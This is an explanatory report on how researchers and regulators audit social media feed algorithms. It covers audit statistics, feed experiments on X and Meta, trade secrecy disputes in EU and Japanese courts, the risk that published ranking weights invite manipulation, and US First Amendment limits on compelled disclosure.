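$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.10 and $p_2$ is 0.12. With 5% significance, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if none existed, which sets the first $z$ at 1.96. With 80% power, it would detect a real rise of this size 80% of the time, which sets the second at 0.842. The result is

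$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.842)^2 \times (0.0900 + 0.1056)}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}840$$

Twenty accounts per group may be too few, even if each scrolls through 200 videos and the group sees 4,000 in total, because videos in one account's feed are not independent. Once an account lingers on a diet video, many of its later recommendations may change. Mosnar and colleagues found that the hashtags of videos in one account's feed overlapped by about 20% on average, compared with 10% for two accounts that behaved identically.

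Statisticians correct for this with a "design effect", the factor by which the sample has to grow:

$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of videos per account, and $\rho$ measures how alike videos in the same feed are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even if $\rho$ is only 0.05, the design effect for 200 videos per account is about 11. The auditors would need some 42,000 videos per group, from about 210 accounts. With 20 accounts, their 4,000 videos would give only as much information as about 365 independent ones. That is enough to reliably detect a rise from 10% to 17%, but not a rise to 12%.

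Having each account watch more videos barely helps, because one account can never provide more information than 1/$\rho$ independent observations, or 20 in this example. The auditors would therefore need at least 192 accounts per group however long each one scrolled. For the same reason, the number of runs in the TikTok election study (323) is a better guide to its statistical strength than the 284,000 recommendations it collected. Spreading the runs over 27 weeks also helped, because accounts that run in the same week encounter the same news.

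### Scraping and data donation

Scraping suits questions about what people post, such as how many videos mention a candidate, rather than questions about who saw those videos. Researchers used to trace chains of recommended videos through YouTube's API, but YouTube has removed the functions this required, as *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* notes.

Data donation can show what individual users saw, without researchers having to imitate a real person. Volunteers request a copy of their data, as the 258 Uber drivers did, or install an add-on that records what appears on their screens. An export file can include years of activity from before the study began. Mosnar and colleagues describe an earlier project that combined donated TikTok histories with sock puppets. Its researchers concluded that users' interests and actions explained only 30% to 50% of the videos in a feed.

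Donated data cannot easily separate the algorithm's influence from the user's. If a teenager's history is full of diet videos, TikTok may have recommended them or the teenager may have searched for them. People with embarrassing histories are probably less willing to share them, so a study of harmful content may miss the people whose data matters most. The file also contains only what the platform puts in it, which can be incomplete, as with TikTok's missing likes.

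### An add-on that reorders X

To find out whether a feed affects people, researchers need to change the feed for some of them. This generally requires the platform's cooperation, which platforms rarely give, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). A browser add-on avoids the problem by rearranging posts after the platform has sent them to the user's computer.

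Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tried this on X with 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 US presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Their add-on sent each volunteer's feed to a server, where a language model gave each political post one point for each of eight attitudes it expressed, such as hostility towards the other party's supporters or support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four points counted as hostile.

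After three days without changes to their feeds, the volunteers entered a week-long test. In one experiment, the add-on moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In a second, it inserted extra hostile posts, which it took from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds the add-on did not alter.

Before and after the test, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts became about two points warmer, and those who saw more became about two points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with roughly three years of change in American attitudes. But the estimates are imprecise. In the preprint, the 95% confidence interval for the first group ran from 0.15 to 4.06 points.

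Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few were likely to have guessed the test's purpose and adjusted their answers to fit it. The changes did not significantly affect how often people reposted or liked posts. The final survey took place the day after the test, so it could not show whether the effect lasted.

The add-on worked only in Chrome and Edge on a computer. On one of the two recruitment sites, 4,293 people began the screening but only 1,753 installed the add-on and opened X, mainly because the others had unsuitable devices or browsers. Volunteers also had to identify as Democrats or Republicans and have feeds with at least 5% political content. People who use X on a phone or see little political content might have reacted differently.

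The experiment is good evidence that hostile posts make people feel colder towards the other party. It does not measure the effect of X's own algorithm, because every participant's feed began with X's ranking.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's algorithm by using the choice X already offered between an algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 participants.

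Turning the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

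Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on the opinions of the 3,759 people who had been using it. Neither turning it on nor turning it off changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

Data from two of the other methods helps explain the difference. Several hundred participants ran an add-on that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed, and posts from news organisations were 58% less likely. The researchers' calculations allowed for the similarity of posts that came from the same person.

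The researchers also scraped the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Someone who follows an activist still sees that activist's posts after returning to a chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off would not undo its earlier influence.

Another explanation is that the two groups already differed before the study. The researchers randomly assigned the feed used during the study, but participants had chosen their earlier feed themselves. Adjusting for age, education and other known characteristics did not remove the difference between the groups. However, people who choose a chronological feed may have personalities that make them react differently to an algorithm.

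The researchers also had to rely on most participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, and 85% said they had done so most or all of the time. X has since replaced the ranking system, so the study, though strong evidence about X in 2023, is weaker evidence about X today.

### Meta's 2020 election experiments

Some of the most influential earlier experiments were not independent of the platform. Academics studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election with Meta's help. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject the study designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the results.

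*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reports an experiment that moved consenting users to a chronological feed. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. The later results from X are a reason to be cautious about inferring from this that feed algorithms have little political influence, because Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they only turned the algorithm off.

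Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, raised a different problem, that the baseline changed during the experiment. The control group used Facebook's normal algorithmic feed, and around the election Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to that feed, many of them intended to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment's published paper did not report these changes.

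The academics found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. If that fall had applied to the whole experiment, and both teams had measured the same thing, then without it the share would have been only about 22% lower in the algorithmic feed.

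Neither condition holds exactly. The fall began on 3 November, 40 days into a 90-day experiment, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the emergency measures' effect. The true correction is therefore unknown, but the 40.9% figure is a poor guide to Facebook's algorithm in ordinary times.

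The criticism is less damaging to the finding on political attitudes, since nobody has shown that the emergency changes hid an effect on them. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects more broadly that the academics relied on Meta's own classifications and data collection, which makes their results harder to replicate. Meta's help gave them access that independent researchers lack, but they depended on the company to tell them when the feed had changed.

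### What outside tests cannot see

A test from outside can show that a feed changed, but not what the company intended. Even if post B drops below post A in thousands of feeds on the same day, auditors cannot tell whether an engineer gave replies less weight in order to calm arguments, to cut costs or by mistake.

Platforms also run experiments that outsiders know nothing about. In August 2026, US senators questioned TikTok about one that had withheld a safety feature of its algorithm. A teenager who died by suicide was reportedly part of the test (Bell, 2026, *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment*). If an auditor's accounts had been in different groups of such an experiment, their feeds might have differed for no visible reason, and the auditor would probably have attributed the difference to chance.

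Platforms change constantly, which makes old audit results hard to check. While Mosnar and colleagues were auditing TikTok, the code of its web pages changed several times, and it differed between countries. About a quarter of the items shown to their accounts were advertisements, far more than in the earlier studies. When a repeated audit produces a different result, the cause may be a change in the algorithm, the supply of videos, the website or the auditors' method. Regular audits with the same published audit code would make these causes easier to separate, though that code would need frequent repairs.

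### Comparing two sources

A platform might also give auditors different answers from those it gives users. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that auditors cannot detect this if all their evidence comes from one interface that the platform controls. Sending more queries to the same interface does not help, because the platform can keep its false answers consistent with one another.

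Auditors can check a platform's official interface by comparing it with a second source that the platform does not control, such as records from users' screens. The two sources need not match perfectly, as long as the auditors know how many mismatches to expect from an honest platform.

Suppose researchers compare 200 posts from volunteers' screens with the platform's official data, and they expect matching errors alone to cause mismatches in 5% of the posts, or about ten. Matching errors alone would produce 16 or more mismatches less than 5% of the time. If the platform had altered 10% of the records, the researchers would expect about 28 mismatches and would almost certainly detect a discrepancy.

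The expected error rate must come from an independent source. If the platform set it at 14%, 28 mismatches would look normal.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on a simulated platform that made decisions about people's incomes. The platform manipulated 32% of the relevant answers, just enough to pass a fairness test. With 127 cross-checks, the auditors had a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation. The simulation shows that the method can work with imperfect data, but real feeds are more complicated than yes-or-no decisions about income.

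Such comparisons have already exposed gaps. For example, volunteers saw videos on TikTok that AI Forensics could not find through TikTok's research API. A mismatch is a good reason to demand an explanation, but auditors have to rule out ordinary causes, such as users deleting posts or view counts arriving late, before they allege deception. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues argue that any discrepancy between two sources that should be identical would signal intentional manipulation, but that is too strong for social media.

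### Whether outside access is enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, the ability to query a system and observe its outputs. They distinguish this from white-box access to the system's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the results of internal tests. The paper covers AI systems in general, but three of its arguments apply readily to feeds.

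Auditors can miss rare failures because a system has far too many possible inputs to try them all. Their results also depend on the inputs they choose. Mosnar and colleagues found that on TikTok, small changes in the simulated users' interests or in the measure of similarity could lead to different conclusions.

Casper and colleagues also point out that auditors with black-box access cannot test a system's parts separately. If a video never appears in a feed, the system may have failed to select it as a candidate, given it a low score or blocked it under the moderation rules. The auditor cannot tell which of these happened, although each would need a different remedy.

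*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access. It proposes such access as the minimum for any audit because it provides evidence about how the actual system behaves, works however the system is built, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

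The paper lists the ease of querying an AI system repeatedly as one advantage for auditors, but this applies poorly to feeds. Each video an account watches changes what that account will see next, and the supply of new videos changes by the hour, so an auditor cannot repeat a query under identical conditions. The nearest substitute is to run many matched accounts at the same time.

The X experiment shows that outsiders can sometimes establish cause and effect without internal access. But Gauthier and colleagues could turn the algorithm on and off only because X offered a chronological feed. In the EU, researchers can make a similar comparison using the feeds without profiling that Article 38 requires. The Dutch order against Meta also makes it easier for volunteers in the Netherlands to stay on an assigned feed.

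## Trade secrecy and the risk of manipulation

An auditor with access to a platform's ranking system would not have to infer its weights from hundreds of artificial accounts. Platforms argue that opening the system would let rivals copy work the company has paid for, and that spammers and sellers would learn how to push their own posts or products up the list.

Companies often cite both trade secrecy and the risk of manipulation, but these concerns involve different people and different information. A rival would want the trained prediction model, the training data and the results of years of tests, which would be little use to someone selling fake watches. The watch seller would want to know that a reply has a weight of 5, which means little to a rival with different users and software. Copying starts to do harm when a rival learns the secret, but the harm from manipulation depends on how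 easily people can fake whatever the system rewards.

### What counts as a trade secret

EU law protects trade secrets through the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016). Information qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- It is secret, in the sense that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it or have easy access to it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
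- The company has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Trade secret protection is meant to let companies profit from investments they cannot or do not want to patent. It is weaker than a patent because a rival who discovers the same thing independently may use it.

A trained ranking model easily meets the three conditions. The reply weight is a harder case because, although it is secret until the platform publishes it and the platform can limit which staff see it, its value to a rival is doubtful. The platform could argue that the number is valuable because secrecy keeps spam out, but trade secret law would then be protecting it against manipulation rather than copying.

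Even a genuine trade secret does not entitle a company to refuse every request. The directive prohibits unlawfully acquiring, using or disclosing secrets, but leaves in place other laws that require disclosure to the public or to authorities in the public interest. It also allows people to learn a secret by observing or testing a publicly available product. That probably helps researchers who infer an algorithm's weights from outside, although a platform might argue that a feed is not a "product" or that its terms forbid testing.

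Each transparency law therefore has to settle for itself how much a company may withhold.

| Rule | What the company may withhold | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5 (ranking) | The algorithm, and details that would with reasonable certainty help people manipulate results and harm consumers | A national authority or court, if someone complains |
| DSA, Article 27 (ranking) | No express exemption, but the duty covers only the main parameters | A regulator or court |
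| DSA, Article 40(4) (researchers' access to internal data) | It can request changes if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but must offer an alternative | The Digital Services Coordinator, then a court |
| GDPR, Article 15 (explanation of an automated decision) | Parts that would expose a secret, but not the whole explanation | A data protection authority or court |

Under the 2019 regulation, the platform makes the initial decision about which information would help manipulators, and a hotel owner reading the platform's disclosure cannot tell what it left out. If a platform objects to a vetted researcher's request, a coordinator can at least reject the objection.

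### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

People who ask for an explanation of an automated decision cannot easily dispute a trade secrecy claim, because they have not seen the withheld information. The leading judgment on this problem is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold the rest. But according to the information it sent her, CK's credit standing was very good, the opposite of what the assessment had found.

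An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already told her enough. CK challenged that decision before an administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed the mathematical formula, her own data, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

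The Court of Justice held instead that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would meet that standard. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. To take an invented example, the agency might say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

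Such a sentence gives the applicant something to dispute and reveals much less than the formula, though enough applicants comparing their sentences could still reconstruct part of the scoring rule. The sentence also has to be true, so if the agency had used one profile to refuse CK and sent her the result of another, it had to explain the difference.

A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule.

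This takes the decision away from the company, which has an interest in calling everything secret. An official who sees the formula can also compare it with the company's explanation. Data protection officials have a duty of professional secrecy. But the procedure needs people who can read a scoring model, and it can be slow. More than five years after winning in Austria, CK still had to wait for the Vienna court to apply the new judgment.

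Most feeds probably fall below the threshold for such an explanation, but decisions about a driver's work can meet it.

### Uber, Ola and Tabelog

Drivers had already won a similar argument in the Netherlands, where the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 on several cases against Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted to know how automated systems allocated trips, set fares, rated drivers and flagged them for suspected fraud. Both companies relied partly on trade secrecy. The court largely sided with the drivers and held that the companies could not use secrecy to refuse an explanation altogether. They had to explain the main factors behind the automated decisions and the part each one played, but they did not have to hand over their code.

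Fraud checks are a difficult case because explaining them can help both honest and dishonest drivers. A dishonest driver who learns exactly which pattern of trips triggers a warning can avoid triggering it. But an honest driver who loses an account and learns only that an automated system flagged possible fraud has no specific allegation to answer. Explaining the main factors without the exact thresholds gives honest drivers some help and is less useful to dishonest ones. A driver who has already lost work may need more detail, which the case-by-case balancing in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* allows.

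Disclosure reportedly went further in a Japanese case, where a business received the algorithm itself. Hanryumura, which runs the Korean barbecue chain KollaBo, sued the operator of Tabelog, a popular restaurant review site, over a May 2019 change to the site's rating algorithm. Hanryumura said the change had lowered the scores of 21 restaurants and driven away customers, and it sought about ¥639 million. It alleged that Tabelog wanted to make chains pay higher fees for better positions in search results. According to the Legal 500, Tabelog's operator reportedly disclosed the algorithm to Hanryumura during the case, which is rare because companies usually fight such disclosure fiercely.

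In June 2022 the Tokyo District Court found that Tabelog's operator had abused its bargaining position by uniformly lowering chains' scores. The court awarded about ¥38.4 million but refused to stop Tabelog using the algorithm, as The Japan Times (2022) reported. The Tokyo High Court reversed the award in January 2024. According to Nordot, the High Court considered the change a reasonable way to bring the scores closer to consumers' views and thought its effect on competition was limited. Japan's Supreme Court later dismissed the chain's appeal, as Particle.news reports in *Japan’s Top Court Rejects Appeal in Tabelog Ratings Dispute, Confirming Platform’s Win*.

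Seeing the algorithm may have helped Hanryumura establish what had changed, but it could not settle whether the change was lawful. The District Court's order was sealed, according to Chambers' *The Rise of Antitrust Private Enforcement in Japan*, so other restaurants learned less. A court can keep a ranking rule secret from the public while two companies argue about it, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the court understood the rule.

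### Amazon's advertisement archive

Amazon raised the issue of secrecy before it had published anything. In July 2023 it challenged its designation under the DSA and asked the EU's General Court to suspend, until the final judgment, its duties to offer recommendations without profiling and to compile and publish an advertisement archive. To get a suspension, Amazon had to show that it had a serious case, that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweighed the public's.

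In *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (2023), Amazon's figures weakened its case on recommendations. It estimated that the duty would cost between \$500 million and \$3.8 billion, and the president of the EU General Court replied that damages could compensate for a loss Amazon was able to quantify. Amazon had more success on the archive. The president reasoned that publication would show competitors how long each campaign ran, how many people it reached and whom it targeted, and that no later judgment could undo that disclosure. Amazon therefore had to compile the archive but did not yet have to publish it.

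The Commission appealed, and six months later the Court of Justice of the European Union ended the suspension in *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024). The court's vice-president agreed that publication would probably do Amazon serious and irreparable harm, since nobody could identify everyone who had read the archive and calculate the loss each had caused, but held that the public interest outweighed this harm. Advertising brought in only 7% of Amazon's revenue, and Amazon had not shown that the archive threatened its existence or long-term development. A suspension could have delayed the DSA's full protection for years, while other very large platforms had to publish their archives. If Amazon eventually won, it could still keep its later campaigns private.

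At that stage, the judges had to presume that the disputed information was confidential. In the final judgment, *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the EU General Court examined the evidence and found little to support Amazon's claim of confidentiality. Amazon's economic study relied on research from 1953 to call information about an advertisement's success "crucial" to competitors, but the archive does not report sales. Anyone can see an advertisement's content, and Amazon had not explained why competitors could not infer its targeting by looking at the site. Amazon also had not shown that the archive would make the site less attractive to advertisers.

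The judges accepted that the archive and researchers' access both interfere with the confidentiality that EU law protects, but considered the interference proportionate. One passage on researchers mistakenly treats public data as available only after a coordinator's request, although an earlier passage correctly describes a direct right of access. The mistake probably makes little difference, because a platform can hardly claim secrecy for posts that anyone can read.

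Amazon said it intended to appeal, according to AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025). Its attempt to delay the archive failed, but the temporary suspension kept the archive private for about seven months after the duty would have begun.

### How publishing a weight can ruin a signal

The argument about manipulation does not depend on rivals. With a reply weight of 5, post B from the earlier example ranks above post A because it is more likely to attract replies, even though A has the higher probability of a like (0.10, against 0.05 for B).

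Suppose the platform publishes the weights and both authors start offering a prize to one of the people who reply. The predicted probability of a reply rises to 0.05 for each post.

| | Score before the prizes | Score after the prizes | Part of the new score from replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Post A now ranks first. Replies add the same amount to both scores, so they no longer help the platform tell which post people want to discuss. Likes alone decide the order, although the company gave replies five times the weight of likes. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

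Authors can sometimes manipulate a ranking without knowing the exact weights. An author who has read only that "replies count for more than likes" already has a reason to offer a prize for replies. The exact weight matters when authors have to choose between tricks. Suppose raising the predicted probability of a reply costs three times as much as raising that of a like by the same amount. Fake replies are then the better buy if a reply has five times the weight of a like, but fake likes are better if it has only twice the weight. Professional spammers can also find this out by trying both, while a small hotel or an occasional poster has neither the time nor the accounts to experiment. Secrecy may therefore leave the most determined manipulators with an advantage over honest users.

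### When transparency improves behaviour

*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that transparency can make sense for a company even when people game its algorithm. In the paper's model, an employer wants to hire talented applicants but can observe only their education and a second trait, such as wearing glasses. Education makes people more productive and is easier for talented applicants to acquire. The second trait is more common among talented people but does not make them more productive, and anyone can copy it with almost no effort.

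Applicants do not know what to copy while the employer keeps the second trait secret. Once the employer publishes the rule, everyone copies the trait, so it is no longer a sign of talent. Talented applicants may then have to get an education to stand out.

In an example that fits the model's assumptions, half of 100 applicants are talented. Without education, a talented worker produces 160 and an untalented one produces nothing. Education adds 40 to output, and each worker is paid 100. The second trait is present in 80% of talented applicants and 20% of the others.

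| What happens | Whom the employer hires | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Rule secret, nobody gets an education | 40 talented and 10 untalented applicants | 1,400 |
| Rule published, nobody gets an education | Nobody, because an average applicant produces 80 | 0 |
| Rule published, everyone gets an education | All 100 | 2,000 |
| Rule published, only talented applicants get an education | 50 talented applicants | 5,000 |

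The second row shows the usual argument for secrecy, which is that the signal becomes worthless and the employer loses its profit. In the third row, the employer cannot tell the applicants apart but still gains because all of them are more productive. The outcome in the fourth row is best for the employer, because talented applicants find education worthwhile and the others do not.

The outcome depends on the cost of education to each group and on how much education improves their work. If education added only 30, the profit in the third row would fall to 1,000 and the employer would do better to keep the rule secret. Wang and colleagues also show that the employer never gains from publishing the rule if applicants make the same choices about education either way.

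In most of the cases where the employer prefers transparency, the applicants would prefer secrecy, because they have to pay for the extra education. Sellers who demand to know how a marketplace ranks them could similarly end up in an expensive competition to deliver faster.

The model is theoretical and has only two traits. It also assumes that applicants cannot discover the hidden trait by experiment, though spammers often can. But it suggests that a regulator could test a platform's claims about manipulation by asking which easy trick each disclosure would make possible, instead of accepting a general warning about gaming. If a booking site discloses that it ranks hotels lower for many noise complaints, some owners may fit better windows, which is what guests want. Others may pressure guests not to complain, so the site still has to check the data. If a social network discloses that it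 rewards posts for getting replies, users may just post more prize draws and start more arguments.

### The 2024 Google leak

An accidental leak in 2024 gave some idea of what happens when ranking information becomes public. In March an automated tool published internal documentation for Google's search systems on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Google removed it in May, but copies had already spread, and the search marketers Rand Fishkin and Mike King published analyses at the end of the month. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from material that might be outdated, incomplete or out of context.

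The leak contained about 2,500 pages describing more than 14,000 attributes, such as measures of user clicks and site-wide authority. Google's representatives had for years denied or played down the use of some similar signals. The leak did not include the code, but it was still useful to website owners who had relied on those statements.

After Google's documents leaked, search marketers quickly revised their advice, but the quality of Google's results did not obviously collapse. This is only weak evidence that publication is harmless. The documents gave no weights and did not show which attributes Google was using to rank pages. Some of the information about clicks had already come out in the US government's antitrust case in 2023. Google had also just finished a major update against low-quality pages, so a simple comparison of search results before and after the leak would mix the effects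 of the leak and the update.

The leak counts against the broad claim that nobody can safely reveal the inputs to a ranking. It is much weaker evidence that revealing current weights is safe, and the example with prizes suggests that doing so is more dangerous. Some signals are also hard to fake convincingly. A website can buy clicks, but it is harder to get thousands of real people to search for it by name.

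### Tiered access

The usual compromise is to give the public summaries, give approved researchers data in secure settings, and let regulators get everything. The DSA broadly follows this pattern. This arrangement addresses much of both arguments for secrecy, because rivals and spammers should not pass the checks for access to internal data. A researcher or official who finds that a public summary is false can also say so without revealing trade secrets, for example by reporting that likes count for more than replies when the platform claimed the opposite.

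Tiered access works less well when the public could use the information directly. Amazon proposed replacing the public archive of advertisements with a register open only to authorised regulators and researchers. The EU General Court replied that consumers can use the archive to learn about the advertisements they see, and that journalists and consumer groups can look for illegal products or unsuitable advertising to children. This would be harder if only researchers and authorities had access. The court was right to reject the idea that confidential access is always an adequate substitute, because a journalist who notices a suspicious advertisement may have only a day to investigate and cannot wait 80 working days for a coordinator.

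Each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak, which is a reason to use secure systems and small datasets. But secrets can also leak from the company itself, as Google's accident showed.

Tiered access works poorly when a finding itself reveals a secret, because vetted researchers have to publish their results. Suppose the team in Madrid discovers that teenagers saw more diet videos after TikTok doubled the weight it gives to watching a video twice. The team could report only that "a ranking change" had increased the share of diet videos from 10% to 12%. That would keep the weight secret, but other researchers could not judge whether the team had identified the right cause. Naming the change would make the study much more useful to them, but it could also help people who make diet videos manipulate the ranking.

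Delaying publication until TikTok replaces the weight would reduce the harm, but parents and regulators may need the result while the old weight is still in use. The team could instead publish a range for the weight. That would help with some findings, but not if the finding is that the platform rewards repeat viewing.

Someone also has to decide what the paper may contain. TikTok could remove whatever embarrassed it if it were allowed to cut anything it considered secret, but researchers deciding alone could publish a secret by mistake, which nobody could undo, and TikTok might sue them. The trade secrets directive protects people who exercise their freedom of expression or reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, but researchers might learn whether it protects them only after publishing, and a harmful ranking is not necessarily wrongdoing. An independent reviewer with a short deadline,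 who could remove numbers but not conclusions, would be safer for both sides. The reviewer would still have to choose between secrecy and publication if a secret number was itself the paper's conclusion.

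## Compelled disclosure and free speech in the United States

Platforms that resist disclosure in Europe mostly cite trade secrets and the risk of manipulation. In the United States they can also cite the First Amendment, which is often a stronger argument. The amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Lawyers use the term "compelled speech" for statements that the government forces someone to make.

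EU law also protects free expression, but lawmakers may limit it if the limit is proportionate to its purpose. The EU General Court applied this test when it weighed Amazon's interests against the public's and upheld the advertisement archive requirement. An American court first decides which level of review applies, and that choice often settles the case.

### Levels of review

| Level | Where courts usually apply it | What the government must show |
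|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that single out speech by its content | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Exacting scrutiny | Disclosure of donors and campaign spending | The disclosure is substantially related to an important interest and narrowly tailored to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Restrictions on commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
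| *Zauderer* test | Required disclosures in commercial speech | The statement is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to the government's interest and not unduly burdensome |

The lenient *Zauderer* test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. They would still owe court costs, and the Court held that Ohio could require the lawyer to say so. It called an advertiser's interest in withholding such facts "minimal".

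A compelled statement can fail the test even if it is true. In *NIFLA v Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that required pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to post a notice about the state's low-cost abortions. The notice was accurate, but it failed the test because it described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject.

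Platforms also dispute whether describing a feed is commercial speech. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Brief in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), which defends a law requiring health warnings on social media, argues that signing in is a commercial transaction because users get access in return for seeing advertisements. NetChoice (2026), the trade association that challenged the law and whose members include Google and Meta, replies that the sites publish fully protected speech and that *Zauderer* would not cover a contested message anyway.

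### Records of political advertisements

After Russia interfered in the 2016 election, Maryland required larger websites to publish who had bought each political advertisement and for how much, and to keep records for state inspectors. The law covered newspapers' websites, and several publishers sued.

In *Washington Post v McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit appeals court held that Maryland could not apply its disclosure law for online political advertisements to the news publishers that had sued. The law singled out political speech and made political advertisements more burdensome to carry than other advertisements, which gave websites a reason to refuse them. Google had already stopped accepting political advertisements in Maryland. The judges also doubted that the law would have caught much of Russia's 2016 election interference campaign, which relied heavily on unpaid posts. They concluded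 that the law failed even exacting scrutiny, but left open whether Maryland could apply it to social networks.

An appeals court in Washington State was more receptive to a similar law. In December 2024 it upheld a \$24.6 million penalty against Meta for failing to give records of political advertisements to people who had asked for them.

### Reasons for removing posts

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large social networks from removing posts because of the political views expressed in them. Both laws also required platforms to explain each removal. Florida's required a "thorough rationale" within seven days and let users claim up to \$100,000 if a platform removed a post without notice.

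In 2022, the federal appeals court covering Florida blocked the state's requirement that platforms explain their removals, because it was so burdensome that platforms might leave up posts they wanted to remove. YouTube had deleted more than a billion comments in one quarter. If one removal in a million led to a successful claim for the full \$100,000, a billion removals would cost \$100 million. The federal appeals court covering Texas upheld that state's version of the requirement.

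In *Moody v NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings because neither court had considered everything the laws covered. But it said that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to include in its main feed, and that a duty to explain those choices is unlawful if it unduly burdens them. The Minnesota Attorney General takes this to mean that the laws regulated commercial speech. That reading goes further than the opinion, which applied *Zauderer*'s wording about burdens only to the duty to explain.

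Platforms do explain removals on this scale under the DSA, but often in stock phrases that would hardly have met Florida's standard.

The Florida case is still open. In June 2026 a judge refused to rule for the state without a trial and said that remarks by the governor and legislators clearly showed that the law was aimed at the platforms' supposed liberal bias, according to MLex's *Florida loses bid for summary judgment against challenge to social media law* (2026). If the courts strike down the whole law for that reason, they may never decide whether its duty to explain removals was lawful.

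### Moderation reports in California and New York

California's 2022 law required social media companies to report to the state twice a year on how they moderated posts. They had to say whether their rules defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other listed categories, provide those definitions if so, and count the posts they had acted on. The state would publish the reports.

X sued and lost in the trial court. According to Courthouse News, the judge found that the law did not force companies to adopt the state's categories, and that the reports would help people decide where to get their news. In *X Corp v Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit reversed. It held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they went beyond advertising a service or setting out its terms and required a company to express a view on politically charged questions. The court therefore applied strict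 scrutiny to the category provisions and found that they probably failed it. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions, but companies in the state must still publish their terms of service.

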